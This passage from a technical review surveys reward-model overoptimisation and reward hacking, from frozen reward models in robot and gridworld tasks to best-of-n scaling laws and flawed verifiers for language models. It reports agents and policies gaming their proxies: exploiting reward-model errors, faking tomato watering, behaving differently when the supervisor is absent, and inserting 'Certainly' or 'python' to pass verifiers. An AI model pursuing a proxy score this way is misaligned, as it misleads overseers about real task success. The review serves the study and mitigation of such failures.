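McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons used to train the reward model are concentrated on high-reward behaviour. In a run with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed the robot already running well, while in a run with 1 million, the clips ranged much more evenly from poor to good. A new agent starts by flailing, and the old reward model was trained on few comparisons that show which kinds of flailing are a step towards running.

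They did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to keep the sampler's practice at 8 million steps but take more of the comparisons from its early, clumsy behaviour. If the relearners improved, crowding would be the likely cause.

The explanation also describes a different problem from reward hacking. A relearner may fail because the frozen reward gives it too little guidance to find good behaviour, or because the reward is higher for some bad behaviour. The published HalfCheetah curves show only true returns, which are low in both cases. Scoring the sampler and the relearner with the frozen reward would help to distinguish the two causes. If the sampler scores higher, the relearner has failed to find behaviour that earns more of the frozen reward.

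Extra practice did no such harm in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to another. Relearners did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues think a gradual decline is unlikely in such a simple task. Either the sampler finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, as a relearner would, or it explores too little and reward learning fails altogether.

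### The unvisited room

A larger grid shows more clearly how a relearner can go wrong. The grid is 20 by 20 cells, and a wall with a two-cell gap divides it into an inside room and an outside room. The agent earns true reward by staying inside. McKinney and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training the relearner by trial and error, so a bad result could not come from poor training.

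When the reward model was a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The researchers then trained an ensemble of five networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used their average output as the reward. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble made little difference to the samplers, so testing only them would have missed its benefit.

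The samplers spent most of their time inside, so few comparisons involved the outside room. A network's outputs for the cells in that room are close to arbitrary, and some may exceed the reward for any cell inside. If so, the best policy for the frozen reward is to walk out and stay at the outside cell with the highest predicted reward.

A made-up example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the best cell inside has a reward of 10, and a network gives each of 200 unvisited cells a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. If these rewards are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be about 13.7 on average, which is enough to make the agent go outside. Averaging the rewards from five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which lowers the highest reward to about 6.1. Some unvisited cells still get rewards that are too high, but staying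 inside now earns the agent more reward.

Averaging reward models helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this for policies that are optimal under a KL penalty. As the number n of independently trained reward models grows, the true return from training on their average approaches the true return from training on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the average over all possible models equals the true reward, the shortfall approaches zero as the ensemble grows, but any systematic bias in the training procedure remains however large the ensemble is.

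McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards are simple. The HalfCheetah reward is essentially a weighted sum of the reward model's inputs. They do not know whether the relearning failures in Atari have the same cause. They also warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training, which seemed to help in their small experiments, may not help at a larger scale.

Research on language models supports the warning about ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. They fine-tuned each into five reward models, using different seeds, so they could compare ensembles of five reward models that had been pretrained separately with ensembles of five that shared the same pretraining.

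In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with one from the starting policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so its errors may resemble theirs.

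Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some exploits. Policies trained to be helpful began to write about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad examples, but their members can all be confidently wrong about examples far from their training data.

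The two-room grid probably suited an ensemble unusually well. Each cell is a separate input to the network, so training on the inside room did little to push the five networks toward the same mistake outside. Text has features such as length and format that appear throughout the data, and every reward model in an ensemble can learn to overvalue them.

Using several evaluator models may not prevent reward exploitation either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from other models' judgements of its solutions. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined. The same thing happened when the model evaluated itself.

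### Accurate preferences, poor policies

The crowding explanation suggests collecting comparisons that cover everything from poor to excellent behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used such data and still found reward models that trained poor policies. The researchers generated trajectories from an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to rank every pair among 324 of the resulting trajectories, giving 52,326 comparisons.

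The tasks were to move a robot arm to a target (Reacher), to feed a person with a spoon, and to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained new agents on the frozen reward model and control agents on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of proxy-trained agent | Success of control | Proxy return of proxy-trained agent | Proxy return of control |
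|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show the comparison suggested above for HalfCheetah. In all three tasks, the frozen reward model scored the bad policy higher than the good one. The agents had therefore succeeded at raising their reward, and the reward model was at fault.

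The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the comparisons, states with high true reward were slightly more likely to have fast-moving joints, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent spun far faster than anything in the data, which made the bonus large. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which kept falling as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. Both rules worked on almost all the test pairs because those pairs contained little or no such behaviour.

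Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speed, greatly improved the Reacher agent. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needed.

Higher test accuracy in the reward function did not guarantee a better policy. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of Reacher comparisons from 780 to 52,326, the reward function's test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The agent's success rate rose only from 4% to 10%.

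EPIC distance is a more direct check, but it has a similar weakness. It measures how much two reward functions differ over a chosen set of behaviour, after removing differences that cannot change which policy is best. In the feeding task, on the behaviour used to train the reward models, a model trained on noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect preferences (0.136 against 0.165). On the behaviour that appeared during policy training, the model trained on noisy preferences was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Any such comparison depends on measuring the right behaviour, and nobody knows what a new agent will do before it trains.

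Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. In the first, they trained a discriminator to recognise behaviour unlike the reward model's training data and penalised the agent for such behaviour. They froze this discriminator too, and performance got even worse, apparently because the penalty gave the agent something else to exploit. In the second, they updated the reward model over 50 rounds, each time adding comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's test error stayed very low. Correct labels on new behaviour had largely repaired the reward model in Atari, but this experiment, which Tien and colleagues describe as preliminary, shows that they do not always do so.

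HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons, the reward model scored the control about as highly as the agent trained on the learned reward, and with 52,326 it scored the control much higher. The agent trained on the learned reward still ran poorly with the largest dataset, but only because training failed to find the behaviour that the reward model rated best. Tien and colleagues attribute the reward model's quality to the true reward being simple, since it depends mainly on forward speed. Their broad data may also have helped, which would fit the crowding explanation, but they also used many more comparisons than McKinney and colleagues.

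### Retraining on a repaired reward

New agents can learn well from an old reward model. *DrS* (2024) learns rewards for robot tasks with several stages, and its main test of a learned reward is to train a new agent on it from scratch. It also tried continuing to train the policy left over from reward learning. In that second test, the learned reward did slightly better than one written by hand, while a sparser reward for completing stages gave erratic results.

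*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a relearning test prompted by the findings of McKinney and colleagues. Its method learns a correction from preferences and adds it to a reward function written by a person. Each round uses the true reward to rank trajectories from the current policy against trajectories from a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. If the original function ranks a pair correctly, the training loss discourages any correction. If it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

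The researchers then trained policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, using three random seeds. These policies were close to optimal in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment for diabetes. Two features of the method may explain why it did better than the reward models in HalfCheetah, though the retraining test did not test them separately. Where there are no comparisons, the repaired reward can still rely on a human-written formula for the whole task. The reference policy also keeps ordinary behaviour in the data, however good the current policy becomes.

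This success was more limited in the insulin task. The original reward gave too much weight to the cost of treatment, so policies sacrificed the patient's health. The repair corrected this, but the improvement disappeared when policies were trained for much longer. One likely reason is that the preferences covered only mistakes that policies could find within the original training time. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. A relearning test therefore supports a reward function only up to the length of training used in the test.

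### Freezing as protection

In some tasks, freezing the reward model protects the agent from a reward signal that the agent can corrupt. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* studies four grid worlds and three simulated robots in which the reward from the environment is usually correct but can be exploited. In one grid world, diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, until the agent flips a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks to +10, while their true reward stays negative. In another task, a robot arm gets 50 extra points for holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps.

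The researchers first trained a reward model on data without these false rewards. They used versions of the grid worlds with the trap removed, and random behaviour for the robots, which was unlikely to trigger it. They then froze the reward model and trained the agent on its outputs in the full environment, ignoring the environment's own rewards.

This baseline matched the oracle-trained control in five of the seven tasks, including the one with rocks and diamonds. The reward model's training data had no examples of rocks earning +10, so it did not learn to reward them. If it had kept learning from the environment, it would have learned the false reward. Freezing the reward model did harm in Atari because it blocked an annotator's corrections rather than a false reward.

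The test was somewhat easier than McKinney and colleagues' because the agent kept the parameters and data from its earlier training. The reward model also learned from numerical rewards, which contain more information than comparisons. In HalfCheetah, a reward model trained only on random behaviour was enough to train the agent to the level of the control, whereas McKinney and colleagues' relearners did worst when the data concentrated on skilled running. For a reward as simple as forward speed, a model that can score unskilled behaviour may be enough.

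The frozen reward model failed badly in a task called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, but the agent loses observed reward for entering it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the earlier data but only half the time in the full environment. In nine of ten runs, the agent's true return was lower than in the worst run of the control. Its observed return was also low, so the missing penalty alone does not explain the failure. The frozen reward model had errors of its own, probably because it had never seen the grid without a supervisor.

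The paper's full method avoided this failure. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It scores both using the current reward model and the agent's estimates of future reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. On the robot tasks, these checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

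The other failure was in a tomato-watering task, where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The agent's observed return rose well above what real watering could achieve, while its true return fell. Clean training data could not prevent this, because the reward model received the same misleading observations as the agent. The full method succeeded only with a separate model of the environment that tracked the real state of the tomatoes, so the two results can't be compared fairly.

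One of the five successes was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but in one of its ten runs the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model. The return the model predicted rose far above anything achievable while the agent's true performance collapsed. The average over all ten runs barely changed. If such a collapse happens in one run out of ten, a test with only three runs will miss it 73% of the time.

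## Measuring the gap with a second reward model as the standard

Grid worlds and simulated robots come with a programmed true reward, so researchers can score every agent exactly. No program can do this for open-ended answers to written instructions, and collecting human ratings at every stage of dozens of training runs would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they call the gold reward model. It provides the labels used to train smaller proxy reward models, then scores the answers produced by optimizing against each proxy. The experiment treats the gold model's score as the true reward.

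### The gold model and the two optimisers

The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that used human preferences to train language models to follow instructions. The experiment has four steps:

1. A policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counts as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% for testing.
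2. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters train on the other 90,000.
3. An optimiser pushes up the proxy score of a policy, which has 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few.
4. The gold model scores the policy's answers at many points along the way.

Gao and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale so that the proxy gap would be meaningful. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled the proxy scores until the preferences they predict matched the gold model's as closely as possible. The experiment has no oracle-trained control, so it does not measure the shortfall.

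The simpler optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other optimiser is reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The starting policy produces every percentile equally often, while best-of-n produces percentile u with density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over the selected answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so

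KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Wahi notes that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the actual divergence. If a question has a single plausible answer, best-of-n returns that answer whatever n is, so the actual divergence is zero.

### The fitted curves

With both optimisers, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found a formula for each optimiser. In these formulas, a and b are coefficients fitted to the data, and b is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

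| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d where the whole gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope, which is the gold score gained per unit of d when d is near zero. In the reinforcement learning formula, a is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. In both formulas, a larger b means the gains run out sooner.

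With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n is 0.90 at n = 10 and 1.18 at n = 100. It peaks at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400, and drops to 1.16 by n = 60,000. The gain would fall to zero at a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20, and the gain falls to zero at 148.

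Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is a demanding test for a curve like the one in the example, because nearly all of the decline lies beyond n = 1,000.

The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy. Alternatives without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. Gao and colleagues also found no good formula for the proxy scores, which grow roughly linearly with d but not closely enough to predict. The curves therefore forecast the true return better than the gap between it and the proxy score.

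Part of the gap would exist even if the proxy's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise:

expected gain in gold score = gain in proxy score × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on the gold model. Noise like this makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If they are right, b mostly reflects how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers.

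### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell as the proxy grew. With reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every size, and only b fell. Small changes in b have a large effect under reinforcement learning because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

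Training the proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and delayed the decline, but the coefficients followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the number of different comparisons from 2,000 to 8,000 improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same 2,000 instead of one made no difference.

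Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. For the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

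KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two optimisers, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked higher. Wang and colleagues report a similar decline at high KL divergence for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

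The formula also gives a rough estimate of what a developer gains by replacing the reward model during training. If k fresh reward models each cover an equal share of the distance, the gold scores add up to

d(a − b log d + b log k)

which is b × d × log k more than with a single reward model. In the invented example, moving a distance of 12.2 in one go loses the whole gain, while four rounds covering the same distance would end at about 6.8. That figure is probably far too optimistic. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. According to Wang and colleagues, repeated retraining does slow overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

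### What a learned standard can miss

The gold model is itself a reward model with errors of its own. The gap that matters to a developer has two parts:

proxy score − human judgement = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − human judgement)

The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and the true objective. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and one of their examples shows that the second gap exists. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water. From n = 10 answers, the proxy chose the correct one, a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 100, it chose a muddled answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At n = 30,000, it chose a long-winded answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct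 answer.

Human approval could therefore start to fall earlier or later than the gold score. It would fall earlier if the policy exploited flaws that the proxy and the gold model share. Shared flaws are plausible because both are GPT-3 models with similar training, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. Those labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas people often disagree, so a proxy trained on human labels may be less accurate from the start. Human approval would fall later if the gold model gave low scores to unusual answers that people would like.

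The choice of gold model can affect which proxy looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the design to creative writing. Its gold model is a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxies were smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the gold model's verdicts. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

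The judges that reasoned were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on a fixed set of stories at every size. But policies trained on the verdict-only judges' labels reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

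This fits the earlier finding by Shang and colleagues that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the quality of the policy it trains. But the gold model is also a verdict-only judge, trained by the same supervised method as the verdict-only proxies, so policies that exploit biases common to such judges would get high gold ratings too. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, the result was inconclusive. Using a panel of stronger judges as the reference would at least reduce the influence of any one model's biases.

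### The same curve with checkable answers

Answers to mathematics and programming problems can be checked for correctness, so the standard need not be another reward model. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They then checked how often best-of-n picked a correct answer. In some cases accuracy rose with n and then fell, so the pattern found by Gao and colleagues does not depend on a learned gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K and removes the fall with a more pessimistic scoring rule.

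Yano and colleagues explain the shape by comparing the best-scoring correct answer with the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of incorrect answers with mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers vary more, the best incorrect answer eventually catches up, at about

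n* = exp((m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²))

Beyond this point, accuracy falls towards zero. For most of the reward models tested, correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones, and the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

Ranking accuracy reveals little about this crossover, as an invented example shows. In it, correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1.

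| Standard deviation of incorrect answers | How often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 73% | about 260 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |

Ranking accuracy determines whether going from one sample to two helps, while the spread of the highest scores determines what happens at large n. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for small n. It shows where the two best scores meet, which may not be exactly where accuracy peaks.

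*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the curve of true reward against n under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. The paper's theorem that this curve has at most one turning point for any true reward is too general. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 80th and 97th percentiles or in the top 0.05%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 17% of the time at n = 1, 64% at n = 10, 10% at n = 200 and 99% at n = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. Khalaf and colleagues use it to search for the best n, which requires true scores for a sample of answers.

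### Ensembles as a remedy

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the gold-model design with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they flipped 25% of the labels in many runs. They found the same general pattern as Gao and colleagues, though with best-of-n it was hard to see without the flipped labels.

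They then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining the scores:

- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a constant times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose four proxies give an answer 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean score, 2 to 1.5, but the second has the higher worst-case score, 1.5 to 1. With a constant of 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score is 0 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second.

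In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, combining the ensemble's scores with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule did not lead to overoptimisation, but taking their mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when some were flipped.

With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of gold score. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold score. This agrees with the view that a penalty alone mostly stops the policy earlier.

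Coste and colleagues also found that a proxy's test loss did not predict how well it withstood optimisation. In one group of five proxies, the one with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are equally robust.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one reward model three output layers. With a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model as the standard, this did about as well as three separate reward models.

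These results are more favourable than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. The cautious rules can act only where the proxies disagree, so they miss any error that all five share. If the gold model shares that error too, the experiment records it as an improvement.

### How far a policy may move for a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a law from a simplified model and tests it with a much larger gold model.

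In their theory, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation s. A prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. Under these assumptions, no method can gain more than

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A policy that ignores rewards earns the average, and because rewards are normally distributed, a move of size K can add at most s√(2K), which is one of the two terms in the minimum. This agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed, which is roughly proportional to d. The other term comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than find the best of those 2pM answers, and the best of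 N normal draws is at most about s√(2 log N) above average.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses M comparisons and ranks all the answers. The guaranteed gain then has log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For large M this logarithm is about half as large, so the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of about √2.

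The practical advice is to let K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Suppose p is 1% and s is 1. With 300,000 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 4.2, and a KL divergence of 8.7 is enough to reach that limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7 and the useful KL divergence to 11.0. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, this means letting n grow in proportion to M.

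To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The result was similar when they replaced best-of-n with reweighting the sampled answers by the exponential formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

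There is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence that they follow a square root. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than the square root. Over this range of M, each function is almost a linear function of the other, so they are hard to tell apart. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

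The theory explains how high the gold score can rise, but not why it later falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy score then equals the average gold score under any policy, so the proxy gap is zero and further optimisation never lowers the gold score. With a real proxy, the gold score falls because the proxy gives confident, mistaken scores to answers about which its data provides little information.

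The recommended limit on K has less direct support than the predicted height of the peak. The main fits test the peak gold score, not the KL divergence where it occurs, and with the largest datasets the true peak may lie beyond n = 8,192. Nobody can measure p for real prompts, so the law can be used to decide how much to raise K as the data grows, but not where to set it at first. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

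## Language models trained on imperfect verifiers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model using a verifier that checks its answers, instead of a preference model's scores. The verifier can be a set of rules that compares the final answer with a reference, a test suite that runs the model's code or, where correct answers vary too much for either, another language model that judges the answer.

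The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to the same question. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four responses pass, the passing ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

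Verifiers can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi found that test suites more often accept wrong programs, because they check too few cases. One audit in the survey used an automated attacker to look for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and it found one for 28.5% of the sampled software-repair tasks. Judge models also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. There are exceptions to each tendency, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that which error is more common depends on what the verifier checks and who built it.

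### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability FP and rejects a correct one with probability FN, and that nothing else about the response affects these probabilities. Then

average reward of a correct response = 1 − FN

average reward of a wrong response = FP

difference: J = 1 − FP − FN

Subtracting the group average removes the reward that correct and wrong responses have in common, so the policy learns only from J, the difference between their average rewards. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 when correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward.

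Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50, so random errors at these rates would halve the signal. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so its J is about 0.90.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes these figures. For large groups, if the policy solves a question half the time, the judge's errors reduce the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses to 51% of its error-free size. If the policy solves it only 10% of the time, the difference falls to 31%. The reduction is larger on hard questions because nearly all rewards in a group would be zero with a perfect verifier, and false positives make them much more varied, which increases the standard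 deviation.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training under random verifier errors. In its analysis, the policy learns when J is positive, and errors mainly change how long learning takes. The policy drifts when J is zero and gets steadily worse when J is negative.

With a KL penalty, random errors also lower the final success rate. By the formula given earlier for the optimal policy, training with a perfect verifier multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/b), where b is the weight of the penalty. With random errors the factor is exp(J/b), so the errors have the same effect as raising the penalty's weight from b to b/J. For a policy that starts at 10% success and trains with b = 0.2, the optimal success rate is 94% with a perfect verifier and 58% with the judge's J of 0.50. At b = 0.02, both rates are almost 100%.

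Some experiments show the tolerance this theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Lv and colleagues, who reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without reward errors. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, making J zero, Qwen did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4.

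### When the policy can trigger the error

The derivation of J assumes that no feature of a wrong response can make it more likely to be accepted. Real verifiers often make systematic errors that depend on some feature of the response, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect verifier to test their effects.

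The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four responses per question. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 new questions. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
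| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did limited damage, even at a J of 0.5. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the policy learned to give them. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every response, so nearly all advantages were zero, and accuracy stopped improving.

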